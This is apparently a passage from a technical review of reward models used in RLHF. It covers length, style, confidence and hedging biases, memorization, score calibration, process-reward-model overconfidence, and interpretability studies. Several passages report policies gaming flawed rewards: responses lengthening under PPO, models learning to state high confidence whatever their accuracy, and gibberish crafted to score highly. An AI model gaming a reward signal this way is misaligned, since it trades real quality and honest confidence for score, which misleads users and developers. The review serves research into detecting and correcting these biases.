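In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three preference datasets and used them to score eight responses to each prompt. Among responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72 for general questions, 0.55 for technical questions and 0.67 for conversations. The labels favored length much less. Always picking the longer response agreed with them 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time, respectively. If scores follow a bell curve, 55.7% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18, so the reward model for general questions seems to have greatly amplified a mild preference for length in its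 data.

This preference had a large effect on reinforcement learning. On general questions, PPO increased the average response from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher scores among responses of similar length. Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. The judges were simulated, though, and may themselves favor length.

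Developers have since tried to remove this preference from their training data. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the resulting reward models on grade-school math problems, where a response can get longer without its answer changing. They had a language model solve each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be longer, bringing the average to 477 words. If a reward model's scores depend only on correctness, it should rank the short and long correct solutions above the incorrect one equally often.

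| Reward model | Short correct solution preferred to incorrect one | Long correct solution preferred to incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The older DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, so its 83.7% must come almost entirely from the extra text. With the four newer models, the extra text counted against the correct solution. AllenAI's model, for example, scored the incorrect solution above the short correct one on 19% of problems and above the long correct one on 44%.

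Every score came from the end of a complete response, so these preferences can't be foresight. They may not be purely about length either. The instruction for the rewrite was to add explanation and context, and a reader might reasonably find the result padded. When Fein and colleagues instead used 64 natural solutions to each problem, the four newer models' scores had almost no correlation with length (between −0.02 and 0.03).

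### Removing a preference from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues also developed a way to remove such preferences without retraining. They collect the final hidden states of the long and short correct solutions, average each group, and take the difference:

p = (mean h of long solutions − mean h of short solutions), scaled to length 1

This is the direction in which the hidden state moves when a solution gets longer. They then remove whatever part of a new hidden state lies along it:

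h′ = h − ⟨p, h⟩ p

Suppose the hidden state h consists of two numbers, correctness and length. Let the reward direction u be (1, 0.5) and p be (0, 1). A short correct solution with h = (2, 1) scores 2.5, and a long incorrect one with h = (1, 5) scores 3.5. After the component along p is removed, the hidden states are (2, 0) and (1, 0), which score 2 and 1, so the correct solution now scores higher.

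The method removes the length feature whether the reward model favors or penalizes length. The rate at which DeBERTa preferred the long correct solution to the incorrect one fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its 45.8% rate for the short correct solution. AllenAI's rate for the long solution rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. The newer models' accuracy on short solutions changed by less than a percentage point. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, average accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

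When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to a math problem, the removal raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% but changed the newer models' accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

An earlier correction, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), instead estimates how scores vary with length and adjusts them accordingly. Fein and colleagues found that on general instructions it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled responses to different prompts. Within prompts, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12, while their own method reduced it to 0.04. The correlation within prompts matters more because reward models are used to compare responses to the same prompt.

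The removal also reduced the penalty on hedged answers and, for some reward models, a preference for answers in a particular place in a list. It did not work for the bias toward agreeing with the user. In one test, a Skywork model sided with a user's wrong suggestion 36.5% of the time before the removal and 16.0% after. But when the user was right and the model had been wrong, agreement also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The removed direction evidently carried useful information as well as the bias.

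Even when a correction for length works, it can create another problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a chat model with a length penalty. Its responses shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but they expressed more confidence, and the model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

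### Do reward models recognize who wrote a response?

Style could predict a response's quality even better than length does. A reader who recognizes a strong model's style in the first sentence can expect the rest to be good. Once the response is complete, though, it should be judged on its content, so an excellent answer from a weak model should beat a poor one from a strong model.

Fein and colleagues measured how much a response resembles the writing of a language model m by comparing the probabilities that ten language models give to it:

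s_m = log-probability of the response under m, divided by its size in bytes
resemblance to m = s_m − median of s for the other nine models

Subtracting the median removes the effect of how predictable the text is to any model. Across 4,800 responses, what remained correlated weakly with the reward models' scores, on average about 0.1 in either direction. But all five reward models tended to give higher scores to text that resembled Qwen2.5 7B's, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

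This pattern doesn't seem to come from reward models giving higher scores to text that resembles their own family's. AllenAI's model is built on Llama 3.1, yet its correlation was 0.27 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B. The pattern also doesn't establish a shortcut, because the comparison doesn't hold quality fixed. Text that resembles Qwen2.5's may be better on average than text that resembles an older model's.

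Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, come closer to an answer by looking at individual comparisons. They trained a reward model 25 times on different subsets of the same data, so that each comparison was in the training data 20 times and left out five times. For each comparison they calculated

memorization = P(correct choice when trained on it) − P(correct choice when not)

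If the average probability of the correct choice is 0.9 when the comparison is in the training data and 0.3 when it isn't, memorization is 0.6, and the reward model gets the comparison right mainly because it has seen the answer. The researchers measured memorization this way in two datasets, with about 58,000 and 137,000 comparisons. They then used 84 features of each response, plus information about its source, to predict which comparisons the model memorized.

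The first dataset, PRISM, contains responses from 21 language models, and which model wrote a response was among the strongest predictors. The reward models favored the language models that people generally favored. When people instead preferred a response from a less popular model, the reward models often got the comparison wrong unless they had trained on it. Similarly, the reward models handled new comparisons well when people preferred the longer response, but had to memorize cases where people preferred the shorter one.

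A simple example shows why training would produce this. If model A's responses beat model B's in 70% of comparisons, a reward model that recognizes the writer but can't judge the content is right 70% of the time by always choosing A, and wrong whenever B wins. The writer's identity would be a sensible basis for a forecast halfway through a response. But in the study by Verhoeven and colleagues, the reward model made its errors after reading both responses in full, so it was using identity as a shortcut or as a substitute for quality it couldn't judge. Some of these comparisons may also have been close calls or labeling mistakes, and Verhoeven and colleagues stress that their results are associations and don't prove what caused the errors.

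In the other dataset, all responses came from one language model, so the writer's identity couldn't matter. The reward models instead memorized comparisons by raters with at most a secondary education. These raters did not differ from the others in their English or their topics, but almost all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. Knowing how a rater was recruited doesn't help predict how a response will end.

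Some style preferences are easier to correct than others. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) remove directions from the reward direction u instead of the hidden state, which has the same effect when the score is a simple inner product. They choose the directions separately for each dataset, from features such as length and confidence. On comparisons where style conflicts with people's preference, the correction raised five reward models' average agreement with people from 33% to 51%. These comparisons were deliberately selected to be hard, so the low starting point doesn't mean that style usually outweighs content.

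### How a length preference can imitate a forecast

Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points per token to its estimate of quality, and applies the same rule to unfinished text. A response whose quality stays at 1 throughout scores 1.5 after 50 tokens, 2 after 100 and 3 after 200. The score rises even though the response isn't improving and the reward model isn't predicting anything.

A forecast of the same final score would behave differently:

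V = expected quality + 0.01 × (tokens so far + expected remaining tokens)

If the policy's responses average 200 tokens, V is 3 from the start. Each new token raises the count so far by one and, on average, lowers the expected number remaining by one, so V doesn't drift upward. It changes when the text gives evidence about the final length, such as a statement that ten reasons will follow. Favoring long text doesn't require estimating the remaining length, which is a separate prediction task that *Length Value Model* (2026) treats as a value function.

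*LaSeR* (2025) shows a log-ratio reward increasing with the number of tokens in 32 solutions to one competition problem. Longer solutions tended to end with higher rewards.

For ordinary reward models, length is only part of the explanation. A preference for length would have to be worth about 1.6 points per token to produce the rise at the end of the Reddit summary described earlier. Incompleteness, which Yuan and colleagues blame for the low early outputs of copied critics, explains the rise better. The rise also isn't always steady. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) cut off meaningless responses designed to get high scores and found an average score of about 7 after 1,792 tokens but above 30 after 2,048.

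A length preference can also inflate middle-token accuracy, the measure that Nikulkov used. A 300-token response and a 100-token response have their halfway points at tokens 150 and 50, so the reward model above gives them length bonuses of 1.5 and 0.5. It ranks the longer response higher without predicting how either will end, because the longer response is cut at a later token. If the reward depended only on length, middle-token accuracy would equal the share of comparisons in which people preferred the longer response. That share was 56% to 63% in the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used.

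The 60.1% that Nikulkov found for the two largest reward models falls in this range. A length preference is only a possible explanation, because the figure came from a different dataset, where length may matter less. Comparing both responses at the same token, such as the 50th, would test this, because the length bonuses would cancel. Methods that drop weak responses early compare most of their candidates at the same length, so a length preference can't explain why their early scores are useful, except where some responses have already finished.

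Fein and colleagues tested the removal method on finished responses, but researchers could run another check by applying it at both the halfway point and the end. If a reward model uses length or style to predict the ending, removing that feature should make its halfway rankings less accurate and leave its final rankings about as accurate as before. Researchers would need to find the feature's direction separately at each point, because a network may represent length differently in the middle of a response than at the end.

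## Do reward models mistake confidence for quality, and are their own scores overconfident?

Reward models give confident wording higher scores even when the response is no better, and the gaps between their scores often imply more certainty than people's choices justify. A model with the first fault scores "The answer is 12" well above "I think the answer is 12". The second fault can occur even when a model ranks responses correctly, if the gaps between their scores are too wide. Both faults matter for forecasting because the start of a response usually gives little information about its end, so a good early forecast has to be cautious.

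### A preference for confident wording

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, made two copies of each finished response and added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other. Reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, whether people had originally chosen or rejected the response. When the rejected response got the high score and the chosen response got the low one, the models picked the rejected response much more often than before.

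Like the length preference, the preference for confidence appears in finished responses, so it isn't a prediction of the ending. It seems to affect the policy, though. On a set of commonsense questions, language models nearly always stated high confidence after RLHF. Before RLHF, the same models gave more varied confidence levels.

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. One fine-tunes the reward model on the copies, so that high confidence raises the score of a chosen response and lowers the score of a rejected one. With Llama 3 8B on grade-school math, this reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary PPO. The labels are imperfect for this purpose because a rejected response can still be correct.

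The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during PPO:

reward = s + 2 × (s − m) × (c − 0.5)

Here s is the score of the response without its confidence statement, m is a running average of recent scores, and c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If m is 1, a response that scores 3 gets a reward of 4.6 when it states a confidence of 0.9, but only 1.4 when it states 0.1. A response that scores −1 gets −2.6 when it states 0.9 and 0.6 when it states 0.1. So the policy gains by being confident only when its response is better than average. But m averages scores across different prompts, so the method relies on score levels that the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine.

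### Hedged answers

Fein and colleagues tested hedged wording by comparing direct answers with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong answer last. The table shows averages over four sets of questions, before and after the researchers removed the hedging direction from the hidden state, as they had done for length.

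| Reward model | Prefers the hedged wrong answer to the direct wrong one | Accuracy lost by hedging the correct answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 34% → 46% | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 5% → 60% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 13% → 64% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 5% → 60% | 27.1 → 0.8 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 26% → 70% | 22.6 → 0.5 |

Before the removal, all five models on average preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged correct one. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, which preferred the hedged answer 62.6% of the time. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. In at least that share of cases, the reward model chose the correct answer when both were direct but switched to the wrong one when the correct answer was hedged.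 The hedge is therefore a shortcut by the criterion used earlier for "Sure!"

The removal also made the preference for directness depend more on whether the reward model ranked a question's answers correctly. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork's Llama model originally preferred the direct version of a correct answer 99.7% of the time when it ranked the answers correctly and 98.6% of the time when it didn't. After the removal, the figures fell to 65.4% and 33.7%, so the model usually favored the hedged version only on questions it got wrong.

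Removing the effect of stated confidence was harder. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each correct answer and recorded which version got the highest score. They correlated that level with whether the reward model had picked the correct answer. A high correlation means the model scores confident versions higher mainly on questions where it picks the correct answer. Full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's Qwen3 8B model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for its Llama model, so the directions removed from the Llama model must have carried useful information. Removing only half of the component gave 0.33 for the Qwen model and 0.35 for the Llama model.

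### Why the loss keeps widening gaps

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores predicts what share of raters will prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of 2 predicts σ(2), or 88%. A reward model is calibrated if, for each gap, the predicted share matches the actual share on average across all pairs with that gap. Doubling every score would leave each ranking unchanged but raise the 88% to 98%, so accuracy doesn't measure calibration.

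The loss rewards wider gaps even on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The strength of the push is the derivative of the loss:

push to widen the gap = 1 − σ(gap)

It is 0.12 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4, and it never reaches zero. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the loss uses a target probability of 1 for every comparison, which only an infinite gap can produce.

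Disagreement between raters would stop the growth. If 70 of 100 raters prefer response A, and training includes all 100 choices, the average loss is lowest at a score gap of log(70/30), or about 0.85, which corresponds to a predicted 70% chance that a rater prefers A. But preference datasets often contain one label per pair, and developers who collect several labels often keep only the majority choice, which removes the 30 dissenting choices from training. The model can still learn smaller gaps from similar pairs with opposite labels, as long as it can't tell those pairs apart. Once it fits every label individually, scaling up all its scores always lowers the training loss.

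*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) says that Bradley-Terry models commonly fail because their predicted probabilities converge to 1, and adds a penalty that limits how large the gaps between reward scores can grow.

### Do score gaps match how often people agree?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, come closest to testing this against individual raters. One of their datasets, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and on 39% of the pairs the raters disagreed about which response was better. The researchers recorded the probability that each reward model gave to its own preferred response:

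| Reward model | Raters agree on a winner | Most raters call it a tie | Agreement with individual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | 0.84 | 0.76 | 65.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, majority labels | 0.79 | 0.66 | 66.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, all labels | 0.67 | 0.58 | 64.8% |

The Skywork model predicted a 76% preference even where most raters saw no difference. Its probabilities on pairs that divided the raters were similar to those on pairs with a clear winner. Its predicted agreement was therefore much higher than the actual 65%, although the handling of ties makes the two numbers hard to compare exactly. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's brought the probabilities down to roughly the right level, as expected from the example with 100 raters.

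But the lower probabilities did not show which pairs were controversial. If score gaps reflected disagreement, a pair that strongly divides raters should usually have a smaller gap than other pairs. That was true 49% of the time for the Skywork model and 44% for the model trained on all labels, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues got 62% from a reward model that outputs a mean and a variance for each response, with no loss of accuracy. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead proposes a group of reward functions in which the share that favors a response should match the share of people who favor it.

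Other recent measurements compare scores with correct answers rather than with raters. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) used RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones. They converted the four scores into probabilities, grouped similar probabilities, and measured how far each group's average was from the share of correct responses in that group. The average of these distances, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. More accurate reward models were usually better calibrated, but the relationship was weakest for math and precise instructions. They suggest that small errors in such tasks can make the whole response wrong, so confidence predicts correctness less well.

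Reward models can also learn to output probabilities directly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to assign a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. On the original RewardBench, the 32-billion-parameter model's expected calibration error was 26.7% before this training, 10.6% after training on comparisons, and 5.2% after training that also used labels of good, normal or bad quality. These errors are for the three quality levels, so they aren't comparable with calibration errors for Bradley-Terry score gaps.

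These findings don't settle whether a prefix score forecasts the model's own final score, because if the final score is exaggerated, an accurate forecast of it should be exaggerated in the same way. Testing this requires comparing early and final scores on the same scale.

### Early forecasts should vary less than final scores

The law of total variance provides such a test. Across the responses that a policy writes to a prompt,

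Var(final score) = Var(V) + average of Var(final score given the prefix)

The last term is the uncertainty about the final score that remains after reading the prefix, and it can't be negative. V therefore never varies more than the final scores, and it varies less whenever some uncertainty remains.

In the tree with two equally likely endings worth 3 and −1, the final scores have a variance of 4. V is 1 at the shared prefix for every response, so its variance there is 0. Now suppose the policy first writes one of two opening sentences, with equal probability. After the promising opening the good ending follows three times in four, and after the weak opening one time in four:

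V(promising) = ¾ × 3 + ¼ × (−1) = 2
V(weak) = ¼ × 3 + ¾ × (−1) = 0

V now has a variance of 1. The other 3 is uncertainty about which ending will follow.

If a reward model scores the two openings 3 and −1, its scores have a variance of 4, as if the endings were already written. It ranks the openings correctly, but its errors are negatively correlated with its scores, so it fails the second of the three forecast tests. Extreme early scores are therefore evidence that the scores are not forecasts, even when they rank the openings correctly.

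Confident wording could produce such scores. Suppose the policy is right 70% of the time when it opens confidently and 50% when it opens with a hedge, and right and wrong answers score 3 and −1. Then V is 1.8 after the confident opening and 1 after the hedge, a difference of 0.8. A reward model that separates the two openings by 3 points gives far too much weight to a real clue. If reinforcement learning then teaches the policy to sound confident every time, confident wording no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

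The law also limits the size of the errors. For a true forecast,

mean squared error = Var(final score) − Var(V)

so the error can't exceed the variance of the final scores. Nikulkov's 4-billion-parameter model had a mean squared distance of 20.58 between its earlier outputs and its final scores. If those outputs were forecasts, the final scores would need a standard deviation of at least about 4.5.

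Passing the test is weak evidence, however, because a constant output has no variance and a grader of the text so far can also pass. In the earlier example of a response with two independent halves, the grade of the first half has half the variance of the final score. Sun and colleagues' two responses about stealing from a bank account differ by 4.8 points after 256 tokens and 8.7 at the end, which fits either a forecast of the final score or a grade of the text so far. The comparison should also stay within one prompt, because differences in level between prompts can hide excess variance in the early scores.

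### Process reward models overestimate success

Even process reward models, which are built to score partial work, make overconfident forecasts. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested them by resampling endings, as described earlier. For each partial solution to a math problem, they estimated V as the share of the policy's continuations that reached the correct answer. They compared this estimate with the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the strongest small process reward models, on a standard test (MATH500) and on the harder AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

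| Policy | MATH500: success in one attempt | MATH500: calibration error | AIME: success in one attempt | AIME: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.6% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% | 0.24 | 2.7% | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 69.7% | 0.16 | 9.3% | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 79.9% | 0.10 | 8.9% | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 67.3% | 0.13 | 7.8% | 0.48 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 75.6% | 0.11 | 14.1% | 0.51 |

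Most of the error was optimism. Overestimates accounted for 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH500 and more than 96% on AIME.

Part of the problem is that the process reward model doesn't know which policy will finish the solution. Park and colleagues show the consequences by using its scores to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

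n = log(0.01) / log(1 − p), rounded up

That is 7 attempts for p = 0.5 and 44 for p = 0.1. Scores assigned before any solution had begun resulted in an average of about one attempt per MATH500 problem for each of the six policies. These scores implied near-certain success even for Llama 3.2 1B, which solved 23% of the problems with that allocation and 48% with 64 attempts at every problem.

This overconfidence looks different from the extreme scores in the tree. Scores close to 1 for nearly every problem hardly vary, so they pass the variance test, but they fail the bias test badly.

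Simple corrections helped only in some cases. One is temperature scaling, which *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also uses as a baseline. It divides the model's raw outputs by a single number before converting them to probabilities, which makes all predictions less extreme but doesn't distinguish easy problems from hard ones. Park and colleagues instead replaced the output layer and trained it on the measured success rates, which reduced the calibration error on AIME to 0.10 or less for every policy. With the new scores, Llama 3.2 1B solved 46% of the MATH500 problems using 64% of the attempts. The low AIME errors are less impressive than they look because always predicting failure would be almost perfectly calibrated for a policy that succeeds 0.4% of the time.

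The original model may also have been grading the steps so far rather than forecasting the answer. Grading and bad forecasting are hard to tell apart here because the training labels combined sampled outcomes with other judgments of each step. Labels from sampled outcomes can also inflate scores on their own. If a developer samples eight continuations and marks a step as good when at least one succeeds, a step from which the policy succeeds 20% of the time will get a good label 83% of the time. A model that predicted these labels perfectly would output 0.83 where V is 0.2.

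## What have researchers found inside reward models?

Researchers have found features inside reward models that track recognizable qualities of a response, such as whether it gives harmful advice. Almost all of these findings come from finished responses, so they don't show whether the network also computes a forecast of the ending partway through one. This could be tested directly, but no published study seems to have done so on a reward model.

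### How a score splits into contributions from each layer

A transformer builds up the hidden state of a token by addition. It starts with an embedding e, a list of numbers for the token itself. Each layer ℓ then adds two more lists. One, a_ℓ, comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The other, m_ℓ, comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The last hidden state is the sum of all these lists:

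h = e + Σ (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

The score is the inner product of h with the reward direction u, plus a constant b, so it splits in the same way:

r = ⟨u, e⟩ + Σ (⟨u, a_ℓ⟩ + ⟨u, m_ℓ⟩) + b

Suppose u is (1, 0.5), b is zero, and a one-layer model has an embedding of (0, 1), an attention output of (1, 0) and an MLP output of (2, 2). The three contributions are 0.5, 1 and 3. They add up to 4.5, which is also the score of the full hidden state (3, 3). A model with 32 layers has 65 contributions. Most models also rescale h before computing the score, but the contributions still add up exactly to the score if every term gets the same rescaling.

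The software library *reward-lens* computes this split. It can also stop the sum after any layer and project the result onto u, which shows how the gap between two responses' scores develops through the network. Its developer tried this in 2026 on two reward models with 32 layers each, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, using about 695 preference pairs per model. The table shows how far through the network the gap first reached half its final size, where 1 is the last layer:

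| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 0.68 |

In Skywork, half of the gap typically appears only around layer 29. The ArmoRM figures are harder to interpret because ArmoRM has no single reward direction. It scores a response on 19 objectives and weights them differently for each prompt, so the library uses the average of the 19 directions as an approximation.

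When a gap appears only in the late layers, the network may still have computed its evaluation of the response earlier. Layer 15 could already contain the whole evaluation in a direction orthogonal to u, with the last few layers only moving it onto u. So a small projection onto u at some layer isn't evidence that the layer lacks a forecast.

### A large contribution need not be an important cause

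Researchers can test what a component does by changing its output and measuring how the score changes. In activation patching, they run the model on the preferred response but replace one component's output with its output for the rejected response. The *reward-lens* developer patched all 64 attention and MLP components this way and compared the effects with the sizes of the components' contributions. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, would be close to 1 if components with larger contributions also had larger effects. It averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

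Those averages come from only three pairs per model, so they are rough. In one Skywork pair, the last layer's MLP made the largest contribution, 5.60 points, but swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping the first layer's MLP changed the score by 30.31 points. The developer's explanation is that the network has redundant paths that make up for a missing late component, while everything depends on the early components.

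Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, because no later component can compensate for the swap. The last MLP's output at the final token goes straight into the score, so swapping that output should change the score by roughly the difference in contributions. A more likely reason is that the library swaps activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter text. If the preferred response is longer, its final token keeps its original activation, and swapping the last MLP at earlier tokens can't affect the score. Part of the mismatch may therefore come from the method, and repeating the experiment on responses of equal length would show how much.

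The distinction between contribution and cause still matters when reading activations. A component that contributes almost nothing directly to the final score can supply information that every later layer depends on, and V could appear in a hidden state without affecting the score.

Labels for directions also need testing. The developer derived one direction for confidence and another for hedging from contrasting pairs of texts. Adding either one to Skywork's hidden state raised the score, although the two are supposed to be opposites. Fein and colleagues had found that a Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B strongly penalizes hedged answers, so the "hedging" direction probably captures something besides hedging.

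### Features from sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret because each one usually reflects many things at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the hidden state x as a combination of a few features from a very long list:

z = TopK(W(x − c))
x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder W computes an activation for every feature, and TopK keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder D then computes x̂, an approximation of x, from those K activations. Training adjusts W, D and c to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Because so few features can be active at once, each tends to respond to one recognizable kind of text.

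Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM whose score is a weighted sum of such features:

r = Σ wᵢzᵢ

Researchers trained an autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discarded the layers above it, and froze the encoder. They then trained the lower layers and the weights w on about 80,000 comparisons. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response.

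GPT-4o described the features after reading texts that activated them. Features for calculations and for ethical considerations had positive weights, while features for offensive language and harmful advice had negative ones. Multiplying the weight of one safety feature by a constant raised the scores of safe responses to risky prompts and hardly changed other scores. The model also ranks responses well, scoring 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary Skywork model nearly twice its size.

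Some of these features may partly detect that a response is ending. One of the three texts printed for the "ethical considerations" feature is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Two of the three texts for the calculation feature state a final answer. If features like these become active only near the end, they could help explain why prefix scores rise there. But the evidence is only a few examples, and SARM computes its score from the last token of a complete response.

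Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, applied an autoencoder to ordinary reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which they had trained on about 102,000 comparisons about safety. They recorded the features at the last token of every sentence, three quarters of the way through the network, and added up each feature's activations over all chosen and all rejected responses. They then calculated

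sᵢ = (chosenᵢ − rejectedᵢ) / (chosenᵢ + rejectedᵢ + C)

The constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative values, and 32 received the top rating for relevance to safety.

The highest-ranked feature shows why such ratings need careful interpretation. GPT-4o described it as responding to harmful or discriminatory content, but it was much more active in chosen responses than in rejected ones (s = 0.59). Chosen responses may name the harm when they refuse to help with it.

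Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to find the comparisons that most strongly favored safe responses. They reversed the labels on the top 5% and trained new reward models. The smaller model's accuracy on safety fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat rose slightly, from 89.4% to 91.3%. Reversing 5% of the labels at random left safety accuracy at 92.8%. The features are therefore good at finding the comparisons from which reward models learn about safety. The researchers changed the training data and not the activations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the original reward models compute their scores from these features.

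### Probes for six qualities

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, asked which qualities one can read off a reward model's last hidden state. For their benchmark, MRMBench, they froze each reward model and trained a linear probe to sort responses into two classes, such as harmful and harmless. Each probe learned from roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labeled responses. The table compares a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B with the baseline that uses the same language model:

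| Quality | Reward model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Helpfulness | 71.1% | 66.3% |
| Correctness | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| Coherence | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| Complexity | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 79.1% |

Only harmlessness differs by more than five points. Huo and colleagues conclude that training on preferences puts preferences into the hidden state. This conclusion depends on the baseline having had no such training, but elsewhere they say that the baselines were trained on preference data too. If the baseline is the plain language model, most of what the probes can detect was there before preference training.

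Some of the high accuracies may also reflect very little knowledge. Probes on five reward models all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that they put nearly every response in the larger class. A probe's accuracy is informative only when compared with the accuracy of always guessing the larger class.

The benchmark seems useful for predicting how good a chat model a reward model will produce. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models and used each one to train a chat model. The reward models' scores on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.89 with the quality of the resulting chat models, compared with 0.34 for scores on the original RewardBench.

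### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied reward models' scores rather than their activations. They had ten models score every token in their vocabularies as a response to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens in their vocabularies, and those built on Gemma have about 256,000.

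Reward models with similar training scored words quite differently. One model's highest-scoring words included "love", "wonder" and "hope", while another model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. The first model gave its lowest scores to words for violence and to slurs, and the second mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear disproportionately often in rejected training responses.

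The scores also depended on the question's framing. They varied more among positive words than among negative ones when the question was about the best thing, but on average this pattern reversed when it was about the worst thing. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was, this effect remained significant in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question.

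When a prompt asks for one word, the policy will nearly always stop after that word, so scoring the text as if it ended there should give the same result as forecasting the score of the finished text. The two would differ on a prompt that needs a paragraph. To test for forecasting on such a prompt, researchers could score many possible first tokens, have a policy complete each one, and check whether the first-token scores predict the average final scores.

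### Where each study looked

| Study | Part of the network | Position in the text |
|---|---|---|
| *reward-lens* | every layer | last token of a complete response |
| Zhang and colleagues | middle layer | last token of a complete response |
| Shi and colleagues | three quarters of the way through | last token of every sentence |
| Huo and colleagues | mainly the top layer | end-of-text token |
| Christian and colleagues | output score | the only token of the response |

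A feature for harmful advice that activates at the end of a complete response reflects text the model has already processed, so it can't show whether the model predicted the advice a hundred tokens earlier. Shi and colleagues recorded features mid-response, but they summed the activations across all sentences, so their results don't show whether an early activation predicts what comes later. They could test this with the same autoencoder by using the features in the first sentence to predict the score of the whole response.

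### How to test for a hidden forecast

A direct test would train a probe to predict V from the reward model's hidden state in the middle of a response. Researchers would cut responses at some token k and estimate V by resampling the endings, as described earlier. The probe's prediction is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state at token k and layer ℓ:

predicted V = ⟨w, h_ℓ(k)⟩ + c

Training sets w and c to minimize the squared error, with a penalty on large weights. The reward model stays frozen, so the probe can use only what the network already computes.

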